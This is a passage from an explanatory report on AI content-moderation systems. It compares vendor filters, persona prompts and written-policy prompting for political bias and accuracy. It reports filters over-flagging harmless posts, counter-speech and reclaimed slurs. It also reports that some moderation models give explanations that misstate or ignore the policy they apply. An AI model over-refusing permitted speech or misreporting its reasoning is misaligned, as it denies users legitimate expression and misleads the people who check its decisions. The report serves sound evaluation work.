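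Vendors evidently make that choice differently. Mistral's endpoint scored attacks on woke people almost as high as attacks on Christians, so in practice its standard covers at least some political targets. A site whose policy doesn't address political insults will end up with its vendor's rule.

Praise for political groups produced even larger gaps. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", such as a claim that they are all great people, Mistral's endpoint gave an average of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. Mistral's endpoint also scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. Positive sentences about "commies" averaged below 0.035 across the seven systems, so no single system could have scored them above about 0.25. A site may have good reason to treat praise for the alt-right, a movement associated with white nationalism, differently from praise for communists.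 But a customer who simply bought a hate speech filter from Mistral would not have made that decision and might not know about it.

Leaving politics off a list of protected characteristics affects left and right equally, so it cannot explain a gap between them. Fasching and Lelkes included Democrats and Republicans among their 125 groups but do not discuss how the two compared. An older test of OpenAI's endpoint did compare them.

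### The 2023 test of OpenAI's filter

OpenAI announced the endpoint that August in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). By December, UnHerd (2022) had published a commentary suggesting that the definition of hate could be used to censor views that conflict with progressive ideology. A month later, the researcher David Rozado tested the filter. In *Danger in the Machine*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2023) combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, and aimed each insult at each of 78 groups.

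The filter gave higher hate scores to insults against the left. Rozado used six matched pairs of names, such as liberals and conservatives, leftists and rightists, or Democrats and Republicans, and the left-wing name scored higher in all six. If the direction were random and the pairs independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. The pairs aren't fully independent, because the names are similar, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

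The effect was small. Rozado reports that the choice of group accounted for 6.6 percent of the variation in scores (η²) for the ideological names and 2.4 percent for the party names, so nearly all the variation came from the adjectives and templates. A small shift can still move many sentences across a threshold if their scores are close to it. Rozado writes about comments being flagged, but the charts show average scores, from which readers cannot tell how many sentences crossed the threshold.

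Rozado's statistical test gives a probability of about 1 in 10^141 that a party difference this large would arise by chance. That exaggerates the certainty, because the test counts closely related sentences as independent evidence. The first analysis of the TikTok videos made the same mistake with hourly readings.

Rozado argues that the filter mostly protected the groups that left-leaning ideology regards as disadvantaged. The full ranking only partly supports this. Insults against disabled, Black and gay people scored highest, and those against women scored well above those against men. But white people ranked just above Native Americans, and Christians ranked well above atheists. Rozado acknowledges that the poor and the elderly received little protection. All the political names were in the lower half of the list. Democrats came 72nd and Republicans 77th, and only wealthy people ranked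 below Republicans. OpenAI's definition of hate could explain most of the gap between political and racial groups, but not the small, steady gap between left and right.

That difference may be an unintended result of training. The UnHerd commentary quotes a paper in which OpenAI's researchers describe training the filter on artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject is either a demographic group or a random object. Rozado's templates closely resemble these sentences, so the filter's scores on his templates could depend heavily on which groups OpenAI included and on how ordinary training text described the others.

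Like any swap test, this one measures how the filter treats the people insulted, not the people posting. A filter that is stricter about insults to Democrats will remove more posts by Republicans only if Republicans write most of those insults. That seems likely, but Rozado did not measure it. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the test is evidence about the January 2023 filter, not the current one.

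Newer products can still treat the parties differently by accident. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), ChatGPT warned users about links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, but not about links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. The warnings had a partisan effect even though they didn't involve a definition of hate and no written rule required that effect.

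### Removing too much and too little

Made-up sentences make comparison easy, but few people write that way. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services on four existing datasets in 2024, sending them about five million queries. In each dataset half the texts were hateful or toxic and half were not. The table gives results for Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments that are often openly abusive, and for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains more stereotypes and veiled insults:

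| Service | Recall, Civil Comments | False positive rate, Civil Comments | Recall, SBIC | False positive rate, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% | 8% | 75% | 13% |
| Google | 98% | 58% | 78% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 72% | 20% | 58% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 17% | 47% | 9% |
| Perspective | 79% | 3% | 45% | 22% |

On Civil Comments, Google's service caught nearly all the abuse but also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Perspective flagged very few harmless comments but missed a fifth of the abuse. It may have had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. On SBIC, both Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint missed more than half of the hateful texts.

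Some of these errors come from where the threshold is set. The researchers also calculated AUC, the probability that a service scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. On a set of partly machine-written texts, Perspective had an AUC of 83 percent but an accuracy of only 62 percent. It ranked the texts fairly well, so a better threshold would have improved its accuracy. On another dataset, Google's AUC was 52 percent, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have separated the texts well.

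Other errors occurred because the services relied on words for particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. All five services tended to flag counter-speech (replies that oppose hatred) and reclaimed slurs, and to miss hatred that avoided obvious words. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) retested hate speech detectors and found that the problem persisted. Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples concerning gay people and wrongly flagged 508, including a machine-written comment that called gay people awesome. Only about 15 percent of its flags on these samples were right.

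None of the groups in *Lost in Moderation* was political, so the study does not directly measure partisan bias. Its results still matter for politics because a filter that reacts to the word "Muslim" or "gay" will make more mistakes on posts by the people who discuss those groups most, including those who defend them, and may miss a carefully worded attack. Which party would lose more posts depends on how each party's supporters write.

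### When only chance differs

Two systems can classify the same post differently even if their makers wanted the same standard. Gomez and colleagues trained one small language model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that affects some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as a published model. For 34 percent of the statements in one large dataset, at least one copy classified the text as toxic while another did not. The share was 38 percent for statements about race and 20 percent for misogynistic or misandrist ones. The copies' classifications sometimes differed even when human annotators had been unanimous.

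This measure is strict, because a text counts if even one copy disagrees with the rest. If one copy out of 35 disagrees, two copies chosen at random will differ only 6 percent of the time. Still, a site that deploys one copy cannot tell from that copy alone which of its decisions another seed would have reversed. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who sometimes decides a case by flipping a coin.

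When a system removes one user's post but leaves up a similar post from the other side, the cause may therefore be chance rather than bias. Chance is a poor explanation for the largest gaps between vendors, though, because each average covers thousands of sentences and much of the randomness should cancel out. It could still contribute if a random seed shifts how a model treats a whole group.

### Newer systems

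Perspective is the only one of the seven systems that its owner is withdrawing altogether. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service, so every site that relied on Perspective has to choose a new vendor and a new standard by the end of December 2026. The four general models all date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones. Fasching and Lelkes used the version of OpenAI's endpoint labelled "latest", so a site calling it by that name today may reach a different model.

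The closest thing to a 2026 repeat is *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested eight systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had judged whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and these annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The systems did worst on a slur reclaimed by Black speakers. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, and WildGuard flagged all of the reclaimed uses. Its designers built it mainly to check chatbot conversations, so it was a poor fit for the task, but a site choosing among products might not realise that.

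Chance and Chang expected general models to differ from purpose-built moderation tools, but found that the individual product mattered more than its type. They conclude that the treatment of a reclaimed slur depends more on which vendor a platform uses than on any stated policy. Most of the models they tested were as old as those in the 2025 study, and their test posts included no insults to political groups.

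Models from different vendors can also agree fairly closely when given the same written policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave current models the rules of the social network Bluesky. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, two models from different companies had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models usually chose the same label even when the prompt included only short descriptions of the labels.

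## How a political persona in the prompt changes decisions

A site can also give a general language model a persona, which is a description of the person whose standpoint it should judge from. The supporters' group could try to apply its own standard this way, by asking the model to judge as one of its members would, without writing detailed rules or collecting its moderators' past decisions. A political persona changes which posts a model flags, sometimes in favour of the persona's own side, but the evidence so far suggests that a persona is a poor substitute for asking the group.

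### Finding 400 extreme personas

Civelli and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment. They had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of the people in PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of people. The models responded to each of the test's 62 statements on a four-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The answers placed each persona on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian.

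For each model, the researchers then picked 400 extreme personas, 100 from each corner of the compass. For a separate test on political abuse, they picked 400 personas by economic position alone, half from the far left and half from the far right.

A persona's political position came from the model's answers, so its description may barely mention politics. One authoritarian-right persona is a local politician who values a pastor's endorsement for a conservative agenda, while one libertarian-left persona is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

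Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B read only text (B stands for billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts). They judged 10,000 posts, some of them hateful towards groups such as Muslims, women or white people, and 688 Reddit posts that abused political groups. The other three models could also read images, and they judged 458 memes. The prompt told each model to "embody" the persona and to let its whole analysis reflect that person's likely values, biases and worldview.

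### Nearly the same accuracy, different decisions

Qwen2.5 32B correctly classified about 80.8 percent of the 10,000 posts without a persona and an average of 81.3 percent with one. The accuracy of the two Llama models changed about as little. The smallest Qwen image model's accuracy on memes fell from 63.8 to 57.3 percent, and with a persona it detected fewer than one in ten of the hateful memes. That drop was not negligible, although Civelli and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy that way for all six models.

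Three of the same researchers had tested one image model earlier, in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), and concluded that political personas made little difference. In the larger study they also compared the share of posts that each kind of persona flagged:

| Model | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
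|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |

With Llama 3.1 70B, a typical libertarian-left persona flagged 3,670 of the 10,000 posts and a typical authoritarian-right one flagged 3,150. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 210 of the 520 extra flags were correct and about 310 were on harmless posts. The choice of persona therefore decided whether the model flagged those 310 harmless posts, yet the libertarian-left persona's accuracy was only one percentage point lower because its extra correct flags offset most of its extra mistakes.

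Flagging rates varied along both axes of the political compass, not just from left to right. The libertarian-left personas flagged the most in five of the six models, but with Qwen2.5 32B the authoritarian left flagged slightly less than the authoritarian right. With Llama 3.1 70B, moving from authoritarian to libertarian raised the flagging rate by nearly 3 points on average, and moving from right to left raised it by just over 2. Oddly, the libertarians were the stricter moderators. Their position on the compass may be a poor guide to their views on free speech online.

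### Stricter in general, or protective of one side

A left-wing persona could flag more political abuse because it is stricter with everyone or because it protects the left. The 688 Reddit posts help separate these explanations, since every persona judged the same posts and the researchers knew which political group each post attacked.

For abuse of liberals, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 69.6 percent of posts with left-wing personas and 51.0 percent with right-wing ones. The odds ratio, which compares flagged with unflagged posts, is

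(69.6 ÷ 30.4) ÷ (51.0 ÷ 49.0) = 2.2

For abuse of right-wingers, the shares were 63.1 and 75.9 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.54. A ratio below 1 means that the right-wing personas were the stricter ones. These are the ratios for all seven targets:

| Target of the abuse | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
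| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

In the small Llama model, every ratio is above 1, so the left-wing personas were stricter regardless of the target. In the two larger models, left-wing and right-wing personas each flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side.

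Most models show some of both effects, and the size of each can be estimated from the two ratios. Suppose left-wing personas are stricter in general by a factor *s*, and defending one's own side changes the odds by a factor *d*, equally on both sides. The ratio is then *s* × *d* for abuse of left-wingers and *s* ÷ *d* for abuse of right-wingers. Multiplying the two ratios gives *s*², and dividing the first by the second gives *d*².

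| Model | General strictness (*s*) | Defence of own side (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1 | 2.0 |

If a model returns scores, a site can offset general strictness by raising its threshold. It can't correct partisan defence that way, because a higher threshold would let through more abuse of both sides. The site would need a different threshold for each target.

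In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, suggests that larger models tend to internalise ideological framings instead of smoothing them out. The two Llama models fit that description, but three models from two developers are weak evidence for a general effect of model size. A less worrying explanation is that larger models may be better at following instructions, since the prompt told them to adopt the persona's biases.

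Annotators had labelled all 688 political posts as hateful, so flagging a post was always correct and the test could not measure false positives. A right-wing persona that caught 75.9 percent of the abuse aimed at right-wingers might also have flagged a lot of fair criticism of them.

These results are a reason for a supporters' group not to rely on a persona. Left-wing personas did not turn Llama 3.1 70B into a partisan moderator. With them, it flagged 63.1 percent of the abuse of right-wingers and 61.2 percent of the abuse of left-wingers. A left-wing group that wanted to let its members insult the right would still have had most of those posts flagged, although the abuse in this dataset may be worse than anything the group would tolerate.

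Using equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing personas wouldn't guarantee balance either. Averaged across both sets of personas, the same model flagged 69.5 percent of the abuse aimed at right-wingers and 51.3 percent of the abuse aimed at left-wingers. The posts about right-wingers may have been nastier. If they weren't, the model had a leaning that balanced personas did not remove.

The personas also disagreed far more about political posts than about other hate speech. With Llama 3.1 70B, all 400 gave the same verdict on 58 percent of the 10,000 general posts but on only 4 percent of the political ones. A single dissenter breaks unanimity, so Cohen's kappa is a more informative measure of agreement. On the political posts, kappa averaged 0.58 between personas on the same side and 0.41 between personas on opposite sides.

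Some of this variation may have little to do with ideology. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four open models Myers-Briggs personality types instead of political views, and their decisions about hate speech shifted as well.

### Models that resist a persona

Civelli and colleagues wanted to know whether models with extensive safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful output, would be harder to sway. For a partial answer, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, gave political personas to heavily safety-trained models and to "uncensored" ones with minimal safety training, and had them look for open and veiled hate speech. The safety-trained models changed their decisions less when the persona changed. They were also more accurate, scoring 69.0 percent on a strict measure, compared with 64.1 percent for the uncensored models.

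In the first version of their paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) came close to saying that safety training makes a moderator both better and steadier, calling safety alignment "a strong ideological anchor". That version reported 78.7 percent accuracy for the safety-trained models and a lead of 14.6 points, which later shrank to 4.9. In the published version, they say only that higher accuracy goes together with resistance to personas, and they attribute the difference to "censorship-as-deployed rather than safety alignment in isolation".

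The more cautious wording is right because the study compared models as people use them. These models can differ in size, training data and later tuning as well as in safety training, and any of these differences could affect accuracy or steadiness. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to compare two copies of the same model, only one of which had been trained for safety.

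A model that ignores every persona can still be biased, because it applies its own standard each time and that standard may lean to one side. The debate forum might welcome this consistency, since a stray phrase in the prompt is less likely to change its moderation. The supporters' group would find it harder to get the model to apply the group's standard.

All the models had trouble with irony, which is a problem for the satire group. Their accuracy also varied widely with the group under attack, so it may be much lower for some targets than the 69 percent average. They were also overconfident, which weakens the common safeguard of sending a post to a person only when the model's confidence score is low. A site that relies on this will miss many mistakes, because the score will often be high when the model is wrong.

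### The model's own leaning

A persona experiment measures how far a model's decisions can move, but most sites don't assign a persona. Civelli and colleagues did not report how many posts each model flagged without a persona, so their figures can't show whether an unprompted model behaves more like the left-wing or the right-wing personas. They also chose the most extreme personas to get the largest contrast. A prompt that describes the site's readers as "mostly moderate conservatives" would probably have a smaller effect.

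The test that sorted the personas is disputed. Civelli and colleagues note that it reduces politics to two dimensions and reflects Western debates. They also cite work by Röttger, Lunardi and their colleagues, who found that a model's apparent politics can shift with small changes in a question's wording or context. If so, the test may have put some personas in the wrong corner. Such errors would tend to blur the differences between corners, so the true effect of ideology might be larger than the measured one.

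The results of these questionnaires depend on their design, as a dispute over newer chatbots shows. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Washington Post found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments in 43 percent of its answers. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got 38 percent with the newspaper's method. The figure fell to 16.7 percent without the newspaper's word limit and to 9.3 percent without its standing instructions to the model. Also removing questions that seemed to be on the fringe of political debate brought it to zero, though deciding which questions are fringe is itself a political judgement.

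Even a sound questionnaire would measure only what a model says about politics, which might not match how it moderates. Direct tests of moderation without a persona are more useful, but those from 2026 mostly cover open models, not the strongest commercial ones. *Two Wrongs, No Right* found that open models err in opposite directions. One classified 73 percent of offensive posts as harmless, while another flagged 60 percent of posts that contained no hate speech. The researchers tried four ways of rewording the prompt, and none worked for every model.

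Models can also find party differences that human annotators don't, even without a persona in the prompt. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), all four model-based annotators found more anti-immigrant comments under TikTok videos from Germany's centre-right CDU/CSU than under those from the far-right AfD. Crowdworkers who labelled 5,000 of the comments found similar shares for all parties, between 19 and 26 percent, and the share for the CDU/CSU was no higher than for the AfD. The models may have reacted to the topic, because CDU/CSU videos often discussed migration and drew comments from both supporters and critics. A moderation model that did this would remove more comments from discussions of migration, whichever side wrote them.

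### Personas and real people

If a persona worked as intended, a model told to judge as a conservative would agree with actual conservatives. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested this with comments that both strongly liberal and strongly conservative Americans had rated for hate speech. They took the majority verdict of each camp and compared it with the verdicts of three open models playing a liberal and a conservative. The table shows how well the two sides agreed:

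| Who judged | Kappa between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|
| Real people | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 personas | 0.40 |
| Mistral Nemo personas | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B personas | 0.21 |

The real political camps agreed about most comments, but the models portrayed them as divided. Solomon and colleagues found a similar error in people, who overestimated how far the other party's views on moderation were from their own.

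The comparison uses only 96 comments. Piot and Parapar repeated it on random halves of the set and got nearly the same average, but averages over many random halves will almost always be close to the figure for the whole set. They also excluded every "unsure" rating, which probably made the human raters appear to agree more than they did. None of the comments attacked a political group, and real people from different political camps might disagree more about insults to a party's voters.

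When Llama 3.1 8B played a conservative, the persona's own verdicts agreed only weakly with those of real liberals (a kappa of 0.17). Agreement rose to 0.46 when the researchers instead asked the persona whether liberals would consider the comment hateful. Asking a liberal persona about conservatives barely helped (0.50 to 0.51), and the other two models did slightly worse when they predicted the opposing camp's view. A site would therefore have to test whether asking for the other side's view works on its own model before relying on it.

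In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) examined how personas go wrong by comparing 23 open models with human annotators of different genders, ages, races and education levels, who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. The traits did not include politics. Without a persona, the models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated annotators, so leaving the persona out doesn't make a model neutral.

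Adding a persona often made the models worse at matching human ratings of offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling a chat-trained model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Because the models overstated how much each group differed from the average, their ratings ended up further from those of Black annotators and women than they had been without a persona.

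In one comment from the study, the writer hopes that old men will "stop trying to tell women what they can and can't do with their bodies". Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B rated the comment fairly offensive. When told to answer as a woman, the model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84 percent, as if all women shared the comment's politics. Of the four women who rated it, two also chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive.

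The stereotypes seem to come from the training that turns a raw model into one that follows instructions. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 models in both forms, and adding a persona brought the raw versions' ratings closer to those of every group. In *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) also found little benefit from demographic personas, which made models less confident without bringing them closer to human ratings.

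*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, rather than asking them to play a member of the group, and compared the answers with the opinions of at least 50 members. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts.

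That sounds impressive, but a handful of people is a low bar. Suppose that 60 percent of women would call a comment toxic. A single woman's answer is either yes or no, so as an estimate of the group's opinion it has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With *k* women, the error shrinks to 0.24 ÷ *k*:

- With 4 women, it is 0.06, which means a typical miss of about 24 percentage points.
- With 50 women, it is 0.005, a typical miss of about 7 points.

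A model that matches four women is useful to a site that can't ask anyone, but a community with 50 willing members can do much better by asking them. Amin and colleagues studied gender, not politics, but their point that people remain indispensable for small or very specific groups also applies to one party's supporters on one website.

They also found that models sometimes estimated a group's opinion less accurately when they reasoned before answering, because the reasoning shifted them from predicting what people would say towards applying a general definition of toxicity. That is a fault in a model meant to stand in for a group's members, but it could help a community that has written its own definition and wants the model to apply it.

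## Giving the model a community's own written policy

A community that has written down its rules can put them in the prompt, rather than describing an imaginary member and relying on the model to guess what that person would forbid. The best current models apply a detailed policy fairly well, and moderators can change the text in minutes. But a model can reach the right verdict from its training alone, so a community has to test whether its policy makes any difference.

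### A policy for the debate forum

The debate forum could write this:

> Remove a post if it (a) insults another member or (b) insults people for supporting a political party. An insult calls people stupid, wicked, diseased or less than human. Criticism of an argument, a law or a party's record is not an insult, however harsh. For example, remove "Only idiots vote for them," but allow "Their budget is idiotic." As an exception, allow a post that quotes an insult in order to object to it. Allow everything that these rules do not forbid.

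The last line matters because no policy covers every post. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, similarly prompts the model to treat a text as acceptable unless it clearly violates a listed rule. Without such a line, the model will probably fall back on its training when a post contains something the policy doesn't mention, such as swearing.

For each new post, the site sends the model the policy, the post and a description of the form the answer should take. Keeping the post separate from the rules helps. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with the policy in the developer message and the text under review in the user message. The answer can be a single word, a score, or a verdict with reasons. The model in *LPG* (2026) lists the numbers of the rules that a text breaks, which makes its verdicts easier to check.

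The forum's policy gives a clear result for the parasite comment. The comment is about people who vote for a party, it calls them less than human, and its author isn't quoting anyone. The model should remove it under clause (b). Now suppose the members drop clause (b), because they would rather put up with some abuse than lose heated debates. The verdicts should change like this:

| Post | With clause (b) | Without clause (b) |
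|---|---|---|
| "People who vote for that party are parasites." | Remove | Allow |
| "Maria, you are a parasite." | Remove | Remove |
| "That party's tax plan would ruin us." | Allow | Allow |
| "My uncle calls their voters parasites, and I'm sick of it." | Allow | Allow |

If the model still removes the first post, it isn't following the policy. If it allows the first post but also starts allowing the insult to Maria, the edit has made it more lenient in general, which the members didn't ask for.

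The reasons a model gives are weak evidence that it followed the policy. ROOST, a group that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, praises the model for being able to explain its decisions in its announcement *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it is supposed to apply. When Chance and Chang gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs, the models repeated the wording of the definitions whichever verdict they reached. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt, was one of the most characteristic terms in the models' explanations for calling a slur derogatory.

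### From fixed categories to supplied policies

With a traditional classifier, the forum would have to relabel examples and retrain the model to drop clause (b). Soon after general language models became widely available, researchers tried them as an alternative. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric prompted GPT-3.5 with the rules of 95 Reddit communities, one community at a time. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, falls between the two approaches because it takes a list of forbidden categories in its prompt, but Meta trained it on a particular list. Its third version uses 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, a body with members from industry, universities and civil society.

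That training makes Llama Guard hard to adapt. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 0.14 with its own categories to 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, a general model, scored 0.44 with the same policy.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 for sites that want to supply their own policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download, modify and use them commercially under the Apache 2.0 licence. The models are an open version of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its judgements under a policy matched those of human experts. OpenAI published these results:

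| Model | Correct under every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

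The first column understates how well the models apply a single policy. The model read several policies together, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under all of them. If there were ten policies and mistakes on them were independent, a model that was right 92.6 percent of the time on each would get all ten right only about 46 percent of the time (0.926¹⁰). The small model does almost as well as the large one, which helps communities that can't afford to run the large one. But OpenAI wrote the policies for the first two tests, and ToxicChat consists of questions to a chatbot, so none of the three tests shows how well the models would apply a rule about insulting voters.

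OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends training one for some complex risks. Few communities have that many consistent labels, so for them the more relevant comparison is between gpt-oss-safeguard and a vendor's ready-made categories.

### Newer models and independent tests

Mistral's Shieldstral, from July 2026, is much smaller, with 3 billion parameters. It takes a single yes/no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence, and returns a score. To make the model's answers depend on the question, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, paired the same harmful text with a question that fitted it and one that almost fitted, so the model could not succeed by recognising harmful text in general. On categories that differed from those in its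 training data, its F1 score was 91.3 percent, against 94.1 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

In Majumdar and colleagues' test on Bluesky, Shieldstral did far worse. It caught nearly all the posts that broke the rules but flagged 34 percent of the random posts, when only about 2.5 percent broke the rules. One likely reason is that Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words, while Calvi and colleagues designed the model for short questions. A community could split its policy into separate questions, but it would then have to repeat any exception that applies to several rules in each relevant question.

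gpt-oss-safeguard has had fewer independent tests on real posts. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested the 20b model on harmful chatbot exchanges and measured detection rates between 71 and 99 percent across eleven categories of harm. OpenAI's moderation endpoint ranged from 38 to 95 percent, although it did slightly better in two categories. Those figures leave out false alarms, which a debate forum would care about at least as much.

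These models are still used as baselines. In November 2026, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared a new moderation model with both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, with Shieldstral, and with general models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8, all of which received a written policy. The new model gets no policy in its prompt, so the older design is also still in use.

General models may be the better choice anyway. Majumdar and colleagues' published rates imply that about 24 of the 1,000 random posts broke Bluesky's rules. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught about 16 of them and wrongly flagged about 13 other posts, while GPT-5.6 caught about 14 and wrongly flagged about 31. Bluesky's own system caught 3 and wrongly flagged none. With so few violations, one post changes recall by four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

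When the models received only category names and short descriptions, they flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate. A community that writes only "no insults" should therefore expect too many removals. But Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules in this experiment came from Hive, a company that supplies some of Bluesky's automated moderation. The results partly reflect Hive's standard.

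Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Google's Gemma 4 labelled some posts rude that Qwen 3.5 allowed. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. When two of the researchers reviewed these cases, they agreed on the better decision only 40 percent of the time, so to settle most of them the community would have to clarify its policy rather than rely on better models. Majumdar and colleagues did not examine whether such disagreements favour one political side.

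### Testing whether the model follows the text

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model follows a policy. Suppose a forum's policy and the model's own default standard agree on 95 of every 100 posts. A model that ignored the policy would still be right 95 percent of the time. Only the other five posts show whether the model follows the policy, and the best way to use them is to change the policy while keeping the posts the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images, scoring how well a model changes its verdict when only the policy changes.

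The forum could collect 200 posts that insult party supporters and break only clause (b). Suppose the model removes 180 of them under the full policy and 60 after the moderators delete the clause. It should have removed none the second time, so only 120 of the 180 removals depended on the clause. The moderators should also run the model on the same posts with no policy. If it removes roughly the same 60, those removals probably reflect its default standard.

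A reversed policy is a tougher test, because following it may go against the model's training. The forum could replace clause (b) with "Members may insult the supporters of any party." It should also try a harmless prohibition, such as a ban on mentioning opinion polls. Training is unlikely to have taught a model to remove posts about polls, so a model that removes them is probably following the policy.

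*Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses two opposed hate speech policies. The permissive one removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people for characteristics such as race or religion. The restrictive one removes anything that could be considered disrespectful towards anyone, and tells the model to remove a post when in doubt. The parasite comment should stay up under the first and come down under the second. Definitions of hate speech can serve the same purpose. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) includes narrow ones that exclude insults unrelated to identity. A model that still calls the parasite comment hate speech under such a definition is probably using a broader one of its own.

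In tests on real models, supplying a text changed the results, though not always as intended. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma to say that reclaimed slurs were not a violation. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They attribute the improvement to a general drop in scores, but the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the sentence partly worked as intended. It also made the model more lenient toward abuse. Adding definitions made GPT-4o and Gemma 2 more accurate but Llama 3 less accurate.

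*To Jev or Not?* (2026) measured the share of predictions that changed when the prompt included a definition of hate speech. For models built to make quick decisions, the share ranged from 2.8 to 27.9 percent. In one case, 19.1 percent of predictions changed but the overall score moved by only 0.7 points, because corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

The forum can check for political bias with a swap test. Suppose it writes 200 pairs of insults that differ only in the party named, and the model treats the two insults differently in 20 pairs. In 16 of those, it removes only the insult to party A's supporters, and in the other 4, only the insult to party B's. If the direction were random and the pairs independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time, so the model probably protects party A's supporters more.

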